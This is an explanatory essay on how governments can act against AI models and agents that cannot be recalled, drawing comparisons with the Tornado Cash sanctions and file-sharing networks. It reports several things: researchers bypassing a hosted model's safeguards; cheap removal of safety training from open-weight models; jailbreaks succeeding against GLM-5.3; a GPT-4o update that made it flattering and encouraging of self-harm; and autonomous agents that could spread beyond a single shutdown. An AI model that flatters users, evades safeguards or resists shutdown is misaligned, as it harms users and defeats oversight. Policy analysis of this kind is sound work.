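# Enforcement against AI systems that cannot be recalled

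## What recall means, and what is left without it

Recalling a product means withdrawing it so that no copy stays in use. A company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model only on its own servers can do this quickly by switching the model off. Other AI systems are harder to withdraw. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone may download, and some AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal with little human direction, run on computers their makers do not control. A government that wants to withdraw such a system has nobody it can order to do so. It can still put pressure on the people and businesses around the system, such as the websites through which users reach it, the companies that carry payments or rent out computers, and the developers themselves. Governments have used such pressure for decades against file-sharing networks, criminal online services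 and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and more recently against blockchain software, but they have only begun to use it against AI.

### A recall that worked

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both were hosted models, which users could reach only through a company's servers. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The department had fairly often sent such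 letters about shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as the online law and policy journal Just Security explained, but never one this broad.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

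The episode ended quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

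The order took full effect within hours, and Anthropic could later repair the model and restore it for every user at once. But Anthropic reported that when it repeated the Amazon demonstration on other models, every one it tried could produce the same result, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of downloadable models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if the finding is right, the government had switched off only one source of an ability that people could still get from a downloaded file.

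### Weights and copies

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. Any of several freely available programs can then load the file and combine the weights with a user's text to compute a reply. This doesn't require a connection to the developer or its permission, so anyone who has the file can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually from a repository, a site that stores model files. The best-known repository is Hugging Face.

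Downloading a file makes an identical copy, which its owner can keep on a disk, pass to a friend, or upload to another repository under another name. If the original repository then deletes its copy, this only stops later visitors from getting the file there. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment written for governments, says that nobody can roll back all the existing copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that when Hugging Face removed one altered model in October 2026, it left similar ones by the same uploader in place.

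*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how an update in April 2025 made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Had the same fault appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released later that year, the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies they already had. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

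A developer that cannot recall a model loses other controls besides the ability to shut it down. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do: watch how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards, investigate, and finally discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. The holder of the copy can retrain it for another purpose, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent and publish the result. Others then do the same to that version. Toh and Jain point out that each step makes it harder to say whose system it is and who should answer for it.

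A user who has the weights can easily switch off filters that sit outside the model and check requests and replies. Removing the refusals trained into the model itself takes only a little work. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. People have published thousands of copies of models with the trained refusals removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can only hope to make the job tedious.

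The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its GLM models and can also add safeguards to the service it hosts. Those safeguards no longer apply once someone runs the weights on other hardware, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For the later GLM-5.3, Z.ai set up a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Such a programme binds the partners who join it but does not restrict anyone else who has a copy of the weights.

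GLM-5.3 also illustrates why recall matters. In September 2026 Anthropic's security researchers published tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that it could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Anthropic had first announced this capability in one of its own models about five months earlier, and had released that model only to trusted defenders. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. On known flaws in web browsers, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, and a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, as Stokel-Walker reported from the same research.

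Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. The timing may matter more. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed the best hosted models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the shorter gap holds, a government that keeps a dangerous hosted model off the market has about half a year before a comparable model exists that nobody can recall.

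Although the release of a model file is irreversible, people's use of the model can still be reduced. Casper and colleagues note that a model can become much less accessible when a provider stops serving it, even though copies remain. The largest open-weight models need several expensive data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, so most people who want one use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for paying users. Enforcers can locate such a company, and it has money and a business to lose.

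### Contracts, file-sharing networks and rented machines

Other kinds of software had this problem before AI did. A blockchain is a ledger copied across thousands of computers that check one another. A smart contract is a program stored in that ledger. When a user sends it a transaction and pays a small fee, the network's computers run the program and record the result. Some contracts include a function that lets an owner replace or disable the code. If the author leaves that function out or gives up the key that controls it, the contract is immutable, meaning that nobody, including the author, can change or delete it unless the network as a whole agrees to rewrite its rules. Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that pools cryptocurrency so that deposits cannot be linked to withdrawals), ran on immutable contracts when the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022.

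A file-sharing network achieves a similar result with ordinary computers. In BitTorrent, the most familiar design, each user who downloads a film or a program also passes pieces of it on to others, and the file stays available as long as somebody keeps a complete set of pieces. Authorities can locate the index sites that users search for files, but the network itself has no centre.

An AI agent is in some ways easier to stop than either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In practice it is a fairly small program that sends text to a model, carries out whatever action the reply contains and repeats. The program needs a machine to run on, a model to use and usually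 passwords for the services it uses. Someone can start an agent on a rented server and leave it running. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's owner can cut it off, but if it runs on downloaded weights, only the company that owns the server or someone with the account's password can stop it. An agent at the top of the five-level autonomy scale that Toh and Jain propose is more difficult to stop, because it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment, so shutting down one machine may not be enough.

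| System | Who runs it | Who pays to run it | Who can change it | Whom an authority can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that offers it, or its cloud partners | The company, largely out of users' fees | The company, for all users at once | The company and, through its records, many users |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer; inference providers | Each user, or an inference provider's customers | Anyone, but only in their own copy | The developer (usually), repositories, inference providers; seldom a private user |
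| Immutable smart contract | All the computers of the blockchain network | Users, through a fee on each transaction | Nobody | Website operators, authors who use their names, some users by way of the public ledger |
| File-sharing network | Its users, on their own computers | Its users, in electricity and bandwidth | Programmers can offer a new version; each user decides whether to install it | Index sites, software makers, users by way of their internet addresses |
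| Agent on rented machines | A hosting company's computers, under a customer's account | Whoever funds the account | Whoever controls the account; also the model's owner, if the model is hosted | The hosting company and the source of the payments; not always the person who started it |

The agent differs from the rest in the payment column. A contract nobody uses costs its author nothing, and weights can sit on a disk for years, but an agent on a rented server stops running if the monthly bill isn't paid.

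### The five levers

A lever here is a point where the law can affect how a system is used without controlling the system itself. Most levers work through an intermediary, a business that users or developers depend on.

Most people use a smart contract or a weights file through an interface, such as a website, an app or a digital wallet. A court can order internet providers to block the site, and an app store can drop the app. The system behind the interface keeps running, and anyone with the skill can still reach it another way. Enforcement against interfaces therefore mainly makes the system less convenient to use, which can matter a good deal when most users are casual.

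Payment services carry money from users to a service and from the service to its suppliers. Cutting off access to them can hurt a subscription app built on an open-weight model, but it doesn't affect someone who downloaded the same model for free and runs it at home.

The closest substitute for recall is for hosts to remove the system. Repositories, inference providers and cloud companies can delete a file or halt a program, but only on their own machines. That may be enough to stop an agent confined to one server, but it leaves the other copies of a model that has been downloaded millions of times.

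Developer liability mostly affects what developers do next. A court may hold them responsible for their own conduct or, under the doctrine of secondary liability, for a wrong that somebody else commits with their software. A judgment cannot change files already in circulation, but developers who expect to pay damages may publish the next model with better safeguards, withhold it, or stop maintaining the current one.

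Sanctions forbid people within a government's reach from dealing with a named person, company or digital address. Export controls place similar restrictions on goods and technology. The US Commerce Department, for example, keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence. Both depend on third parties such as banks, chip sellers and cloud companies, which refuse to deal with the target because they fear penalties themselves. Sanctions are therefore partly a way to put pressure on payment, hosting and interfaces at the same time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce risk after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June letter to Anthropic was also an export control, and it worked completely because Anthropic controlled access to the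 models. But copies of an open-weight model soon spread to many countries, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international interest.

### How to tell whether a lever works

The public has more reason to care whether people still use a model than whether a site is down or a file is gone, which is what enforcers often report. In an invented example, 1,000 people a month use a stripped model from one repository, 50 of them for crime. When the repository deletes the model, 600 of the 1,000 give up and 400 find another copy.

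Total use has fallen by 60%. Displacement, the part of the suppressed activity that moves to another tool, site or country, is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. In general, the net fall equals the activity suppressed at the target multiplied by one minus the displacement share, here 1,000 × (1 − 0.4) = 600. Harmful use may change by a very different amount. If criminals search harder than other users and 45 of the 50 found another copy, harmful use has fallen by only 10%. The other 595 people who gave up were doing nothing unlawful, and their loss is collateral harm, like that of the American users who lost Fable 5 under an order about foreigners. The remaining measure is how long the fall lasts. If half of those who gave up come back within a month because someone has uploaded the file again, the 60% fall shrinks to 30%.

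How much displacement weakens enforcement depends on what people move to. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that an open-weight release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it changes the risk compared with the tools people already have. The same reasoning applies to removing a model, which achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to find and more if the next best is clearly worse.

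These quantities are hard to observe for AI. Casper and colleagues list tracking how open-weight models spread and how people use them among the basic problems of managing their risks. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one downloaded copy may serve all of an inference provider's customers and another may never be used. A public blockchain, by contrast, records the date and amount of every transaction, so researchers can follow the use of a smart contract from before a sanction to long after it.

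## What theory predicts about indirect enforcement

Measurements of how people use AI models are scarce, so expectations about the five levers rest partly on older theory. By the 1980s, economists had a simple model of when a person breaks the law, and legal scholars were asking when the law should pressure a third party to stop someone else's wrongdoing. Some of their predictions fit a downloaded model less well than they fit a website or a blockchain program.

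### When an intermediary is worth regulating

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term gatekeeper liability for the legal responsibility of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applied the idea to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to step in. Third, it must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or where else they could take their business. Fourth, the law must be able to get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the cost to innocent third parties.

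An intermediary is therefore worth regulating when it can detect misuse, users cannot easily get around it, and refusing service does little harm to it or its honest customers. AI intermediaries differ a good deal in how well they can detect misuse. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that a company giving access to a model can see how customers open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their queries follow, long before any regulator could. (Stout was writing mainly about rivals who harvest a model's answers to train their own.) A repository can record a download but not what the user does with the file, and a payment company sees only the merchant and the amount. However, a user can find another repository in minutes, while a merchant that the big card companies refuse has few alternatives.

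Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeepers that act as bouncers and those that act as chaperones. A bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test, as a card company does when it drops a named app. A chaperone knows its clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. An inference provider that reads its users' requests comes close to being one. Chaperones can catch more, but they must make difficult judgements. For example, a defender's request to find a flaw in software looks much the same as an attacker's.

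Stout calls companies that provide access to models possible "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse most cheaply. MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, argues that being the least-cost avoider isn't enough to justify making a party responsible. Lawmakers should also ask whether the market has failed, whether the benefits exceed the costs and whether the burden is fair. MacCarthy is a former Visa executive, and Visa would bear such duties, but the argument holds. If a payment company could prevent $100 of harm for $200, and anyone else would need $500, it would be the least-cost avoider, but requiring it to act would still waste $100.

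The best-known case that pressure on intermediaries works online is Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). One of their examples is Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea where a company offered to host material out of governments' reach. According to Gannon's retelling in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, the operators discovered that they could not reach customers without card companies to take payments and telecoms companies to carry the data. In *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), Kerr found the book persuasive but thought its examples favoured its argument, and he listed nine that suggest the opposite. In 2004, for instance, US prosecutors charged only 94 people under the federal computer-crime statute, although outsiders were frequently attacking every computer on the internet.

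The theory has less to offer when there is no intermediary left to pressure. Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 and closed. According to Zittrain, its program kept working, and users lost only the website where their friends could get a copy. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software authors and ask them to write programs that could be recalled or modified after installation. (Model weights are poorly suited to such a function, because whoever holds them chooses the program that loads them.) He also expected liability to fall unevenly. Large companies can afford lawyers, and anonymous amateurs are hard to find and usually can't pay, so a broad rule would mostly drive out the law-abiding developers in between.

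### Who gives up and who stays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than any other use of the same time and resources. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else but different benefits and costs. For someone who treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100, the rule becomes:

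benefit > added cost + (probability of punishment × size of punishment)

The benefit is what the person gains from the act beyond what their best alternative would give them. The added burden is the extra money, time and skill the person needs because of a lever.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a tool, which is worth $20 a month to 900 casual users and $500 a month to 100 determined ones. A court then orders internet providers to block the tool's website. Nobody faces a penalty, but getting round the block takes effort that each user values at $30 a month. The casual users give up, because $30 is more than the tool is worth to them, and the determined users stay. Use falls by 90%, but if only the determined users were doing harm, the harm doesn't fall at all. Meanwhile, the casual users lose $18,000 a month in value, and the determined users put in $3,000 worth of extra effort a month.

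Penalties could in principle drive out the rest. The expected penalty would have to exceed $470, the gap between $500 and the $30 they already pay. If enforcers catch one user in ten, the fine has to exceed $4,700. If they catch one in a thousand, which is probably more realistic for people who run a model at home, it has to exceed $470,000. In this calculation, a larger fine fully makes up for a smaller chance of being caught. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance matters more than the size of the punishment. If they are right, huge fines that almost nobody pays will deter less than the calculation implies.

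The same formula explains why governments prefer to threaten companies. An inference provider that earns $1,000 from offering a model, and has an even chance of being caught, will drop the model if the fine is more than $2,000. The provider has much less at stake in any one model than a determined user has, and its decision affects all its customers. Kerr argues that businesses are generally easier to regulate than individuals, because they are easier to find and more likely to be able to pay, and that the general public is easier to regulate than a few dedicated wrongdoers.

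Whether a 90% fall counts as success depends on the aim. Kerr compares copyright, which works if enough people still buy music to keep musicians and labels in business, with Chinese censorship, which fails if millions of people get round it. Goldsmith and Wu wrote that government controls "need not be perfect to be effective", and Gannon likens this to a speed limit, which many drivers break but few break by much. Movius (2007) replied that the people who evade controls may be the ones who matter most. For AI, either view can be right, depending on the harm. Enforcement that stops casual users would prevent most of the harm from thousands of teenagers using an app to make sexual images of classmates, but would do almost nothing to stop one skilled group from using a model to attack a power grid.

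### Where the others go

The example so far assumes that everyone who leaves the tool stops. If 40% of them move to another tool instead, a 70% fall at the site is a net fall of only 42%.

The deterrence model also helps predict how large the displaced share will be. A user who faces a new cost of $30 can pay it, quit or switch. If finding the same file on another site takes only $5 worth of time, even a casual user who values the tool at $20 will switch. The blocked site then loses all its users, but total use doesn't fall. A lever therefore can't cost users more than the trouble of switching to the nearest substitute plus any loss in quality.

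An exact copy of a model works as well as the original, so displacement should be high when one repository deletes a file that others still carry. It should be lower when all the large inference providers drop a model, because users must then find their own hardware. The founder of Drupal, a widely used program for building websites, proposes a related test in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. Before a government blocks a model's release, it should have clear evidence that the block would reduce the danger and not merely shift access to another country or distribution channel.

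Even a correct forecast may not stay correct for long. Kerr argues that one can judge the success of online enforcement only in the near term, because users get around each measure and enforcers respond with another.

### Mixers and models

Much of the evidence on software that nobody can withdraw comes from blockchain programs, especially the mixer Tornado Cash, and it only partly applies to AI.

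A mixer gives each user more privacy when more people use it. If 1,000 people have made identical deposits, an outsider with no other clues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor. If 900 of them had stayed away, the chance would be 1 in 100. *Anonymity Loves Company* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2005) describes this as a network effect.

This changes the prediction for the 100 determined users. If, as a rough assumption, a mixer's value to them shrinks in proportion to the crowd, it falls from $500 to $50 once the 900 casual users leave. The determined users still stay because getting round the block costs only $30, but an extra $25 cost would now drive them out. But the crowd also includes lawful users. A 2022 Fordham Law commentary on the Tornado Cash sanctions gives the example of a Russian who wants to donate to Ukraine's defence without the Russian government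 finding out. Enforcement against a mixer weakens money launderers' cover partly by scaring such people away.

A downloaded model works as well for one user as for a million. A determined user therefore loses nothing at first when casual users leave, though the software around the model may slowly get worse as fewer volunteers maintain it. Measures that mainly deter casual users, such as blocking a website or removing an app, should therefore be less effective against models than against mixers.

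However, the cost of running large AI models makes rules on them easier to enforce. A smart contract costs its user only a small fee, while a large model needs expensive chips that its user must own or rent. Renting requires an account and regular payments, and the provider can refuse. Restricting hosting is therefore more effective against large models than against smart contracts, as is restricting payments, to the extent that it stops users from paying for the machines. Neither helps against a small model that runs on a laptop. Cutting off the developer's income is less promising because, as Stout notes, open weights cost almost nothing to copy and bring in no revenue that a government could embargo.

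Because a blockchain's ledger is public, an American who pays into a sanctioned mixer leaves lasting evidence of the offence, provided the authorities can connect the paying address to a person. This raises the probability of punishment in the formula. A cryptocurrency exchange can also see that coins have come out of a mixer and refuse them, which raises the added cost. A person who runs a model at home leaves no public record, and the text it produces doesn't carry a reliable trace of its origin. Sanctions aimed at users should therefore work less well for models than for mixers, unless the users go through an inference provider that keeps logs.

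Developer liability, by contrast, looks stronger for AI. A programmer can replace a mixer by copying its code, but training a large new model takes a company with money, staff and chips. A court can find such a company and make it pay. The company's choices about its next release also matter more as its current model falls behind newer ones. This advantage disappears with stripped models, whose makers are often as hard to find as Zittrain's anonymous amateurs.

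### Sanctioning something that cannot respond

Fordham Law objected in principle to sanctions on immutable software. The US Treasury describes the goal of its sanctions as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". A head of state can change their behavior, and so could the staff of Blender.io, a company-run mixer that the Treasury had sanctioned three months before Tornado Cash. But in May 2020, the operators of Tornado Cash had given up their power to alter its contracts. Three of the contracts carried out 9,052 transactions in the two months after the sanctions, and Fordham Law concluded that the sanctions were ineffective and would remain so.

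Sanctions act on the people and businesses around a contract. Fordham Law concedes that they deterred Americans from using the mixer. It treats this as collateral damage, but deterring users is also how the sanctions work. The 9,052 transactions don't show that deterrence failed, because Fordham Law gives no figure for the months before the sanctions. The objection does identify a difficulty, though. If the purpose is to change the target's behaviour, sanctions on an immutable contract have no natural end, because the contract cannot change.

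The objection is weaker for open AI models. The weights cannot respond either, but usually a developer can decide differently about the next model. Much then depends on which decisions the law holds developers responsible for. In the dri.es essay, Drupal's founder argues that duties should follow control. Model developers would answer for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. If the law counted only continuing control, a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control, as the operators of Tornado Cash did. Counting the decision to release prevents this, because the developer controlled that decision.

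## What blockchain records show about the Tornado Cash sanctions

Fordham Law judged the sanctions on Tornado Cash ineffective but gave no figure for earlier use. The public ledger of Ethereum, the blockchain where the mixer started, contains this data, and several research groups have since used it to compare the years before and after August 2022. They agree that use fell steeply but disagree about how much money stayed in the mixer. One group also found that many thieves kept using it.

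### From deposit to withdrawal

Tornado Cash accepts only fixed sums, which in its main Ethereum pools are 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, the blockchain's own currency. If users could deposit any amount, an observer could match a deposit of 7.31 ether to a withdrawal of 7.31 ether.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how a user deposits 1 ether in a Tornado Cash pool. The user's computer first generates a random secret and uses it to calculate a commitment, a number that reveals nothing about the secret. The user keeps the secret and sends the ether and the commitment to the pool's smart contract, which adds the commitment to a public list.

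When the user withdraws, perhaps months later, their computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that lets the contract check that the user knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list, without revealing which one. The proof comes with a one-time code derived from the secret. The contract records the code and rejects any later withdrawal that carries it, so nobody can claim the same deposit twice. It then pays 1 ether to the address the user has named.

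The receiving address should be new, but a new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it ether from the old address would expose the link between them. Many users therefore pay a relayer, who submits the withdrawal for them and covers the fee. On a withdrawal of 1 ether, the relayer might keep 0.02 and pass on 0.98.

The contract can run without anyone's permission. But most users also depended on a website to prepare the transaction, a company to pass it to the Ethereum network, and often a relayer. The people running any of these services could refuse to serve a user.

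### What the Treasury ordered and what companies did

When the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced the sanctions on 8 August, it said that Tornado Cash had helped launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Over $455 million of this came from thefts by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The order blocked any Tornado Cash property under U.S. jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with it.

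The Treasury's $7 billion figure is questionable because it apparently counts nearly everything that went into the mixer. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit by the blockchain data company Bitquery, gives quarterly values for all ether deposits into the mixer on Ethereum, which total about $7.4 billion up to June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that estimated about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

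Within hours of the sanctions, the mixer's website disappeared, along with its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Emails to the founders bounced. GitHub said trade law required it to restrict sanctioned parties, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash’s Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022). The software news site LWN reported that GitHub also suspended the accounts of the code's contributors. Supporters posted copies of the code and the website the same day. The National Law Review reported that in September the Treasury confirmed that Americans could copy and publish the code as long as they did not transact with the mixer.

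A website that works with Ethereum sends its requests through a computer on the network, and many sites rent access to one. Infura and Alchemy, two large suppliers of this access, cut off the Tornado Cash site by the day after the sanctions. Infura's owner told The Block that, as a US company, it had to stop serving the mixer, which had been a client (*Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash*, 2022). People who could send commands directly to the mixer's contracts were still able to use it.

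The relayers also had something to lose. According to Bitquery, three of the largest processed their last withdrawal within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never came back.

The sanctions were most effective against the mixer's smaller pools for USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar). The consortium that issued USDC could freeze tokens at any address, and it froze at least 75,000 USDC, including the tokens in the mixer's own pool, according to The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*. Bitquery found that the dollar-stablecoin pools went two years without a deposit. A pool for DAI, a dollar token that no issuer can freeze, took in about $46 million from 2023 to 2025. The USDC pools had never held much, but the contrast suggests that an intermediary that controls the asset can do far more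 than one that controls a website.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, four months after a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The delisting covered the website and the contracts but left one developer, Roman Semenov, under sanctions, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

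### How far use fell

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted transactions in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards. Withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341. Together that is a fall of about 72%. At the earlier pace, two months would have brought nearly 20,000 transactions, more than twice the 9,052 that Fordham Law took as a sign of failure. (The comparison is rough, because Fordham Law counted only three contracts.)

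Investors reacted as strongly as users. TORN, the token whose holders vote on changes to the mixer, had a total market value of $40 million the day before the sanctions announcement and lost 60% of it over the next few days. In May 2023, when an attacker seized control of the voting, the token's price fell by only 40% and then recovered.

The Zurich study by Cristodaro and colleagues covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to June 2025. It reports that volumes on all three blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. Its starting point for Ethereum, an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, looks too high and was probably a peak. At that rate, the mixer would have received about 500,000 deposits in two and a half years, but the study's own table lists only 201,751 for its entire history on Ethereum.

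Weekly deposits to Tornado Cash did fall by roughly 90% when measured from the busy spring of 2022. Bitquery's figures show about 1,730 deposits a week from April to June 2022 and 230 a week from October to December, a fall of 87%. The fall in the New York study is smaller because its "before" average includes the mixer's first, quiet months.

Use of Tornado Cash fell by nearly the same proportion on the other two blockchains, even though they depend less on American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this happened because large wallets use the same compliance software on every chain and many users moved their money through Ethereum first. An American order can therefore reach well beyond American users if foreign users rely on the same tools.

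*Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) compared the 957 days of Tornado Cash sanctions with the 966 days before them. Deposits fell by 71%, from 3.49 million ether to 1.01 million, and the number of addresses making deposits fell by 77%.

Law-abiding users may have left in the largest numbers. Wu and Bear found that before the sanctions, about 14% of depositors had received money from a centralised exchange, a company that holds customers' coins and usually checks their identity. Afterwards, the share was under 3%, while the share with money from unidentified addresses rose from 76% to 95%. The drop fits the prediction that casual users give up first, but it doesn't prove it, because some exchanges had begun to block dealings with the mixer. A customer who wanted to keep an account therefore had good reason to pass the money through an unidentified address first.

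### The companies that assemble blocks

Sanctions could also have worked by keeping the mixer's transactions off the blockchain. Roughly every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks a participant at random, called a proposer, to add the next block of transactions. The proposer usually takes a block from a builder, a specialist that chooses and orders transactions to earn as much as possible. The proposer can see who built the block and how much the builder will pay, but not what is in it.

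A builder can therefore leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and a proposer can avoid builders that include them. Brownworth and colleagues call this cooperation because it was unclear whether the law required it. They found that some proposers never added a block containing the mixer's transactions, but the two largest, which accounted for 40% of blocks, kept adding such blocks throughout.

For the first year of the sanctions, several large block builders included the mixer's transactions. On 17 August 2023 a US court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving those transactions out. From then until December, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, processed nearly all the mixer transactions that the 12 largest builders handled. Titan and, for a short time, Faith Builder made more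 than half of all the blocks that contained such transactions.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that clear law persuades companies to cooperate. But US prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's founders in the same month as the ruling, and the charges may have frightened block builders as much as the ruling did. The researchers also find that blocks with the mixer's transactions carried fees 15% to 23% lower than others. They infer that the builders who still included these transactions acted from philosophical conviction rather than for money, but those builders may simply not have bothered to install a filter.

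The study calls Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because so much of it depended on one firm. But users would barely have noticed how few willing builders were left. If only Titan accepted the mixer's transactions, a user would wait nine or ten blocks on average, or about two minutes. Losing the last willing builder would matter more than losing all the others, and anyone is allowed to become a builder.

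Liu and colleagues found that, over the whole sanctions period, only 19% of blocks came from producers that consistently refused Tornado Cash transactions. Both studies can be right, because a builder that began refusing halfway through counts as cooperative from that date in the New York study, but does not count as a full enforcer in the Birmingham study.

Users who had withdrawn money from Tornado Cash could spend it as easily as anyone else, because even the strict builders checked only whether a transaction dealt directly with the mixer. The strictest, rsync-builder, made 10.8% of all blocks and the same share of blocks containing a transaction from someone whose entire balance came from Tornado Cash.

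An Ethereum user's transaction waits in a public queue until a willing builder picks it up, whereas someone whose usual repository has removed an AI model has to search for another repository.

### Thieves kept using it

Liu and colleagues also checked what happened to the money stolen in 80 attacks, which they took from a public database of Ethereum-related thefts of more than $100,000. In nine cases the victims got their money back, and in 11 the thieves held on to it in coins that nobody can freeze. In the other 60, somebody was actively laundering the money, and Tornado Cash was the main method in 47 of these (78%). In 35 cases the attackers had also used money from Tornado Cash to set up the attack.

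The three days with the highest deposit totals during the sanctions all followed thefts. On 8 August 2024, exactly two years after the Treasury announced the sanctions, one thief accounted for 99.5% of the day's deposits. The money came from the Nomad theft, which the Treasury had named in its announcement.

The study concludes that the sanctions failed to deter malicious actors, but its figures support a narrower claim. It does not report how many thieves used the mixer before August 2022, so the 78% share could be lower than it was before the sanctions. The share is 66% if all 71 attacks in which the money stayed stolen are counted. Counting incidents also gives a small theft the same weight as a huge one. Wu and Bear write that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers for other routes, such as services that move coins from one blockchain to another.

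Still, the mixer remained useful to people who had already committed a serious crime. They had little reason to worry about a further offence, and they could use the mixer without its website. The deterrence model from the 1970s predicts this pattern. Because of it, a 71% fall in deposits is a poor measure of the fall in harm.

### Why the studies disagree about balances

The ether that people have deposited and not yet withdrawn makes it hard to tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. If this balance stays high, the mixer can still provide privacy even in weeks when few people use it.

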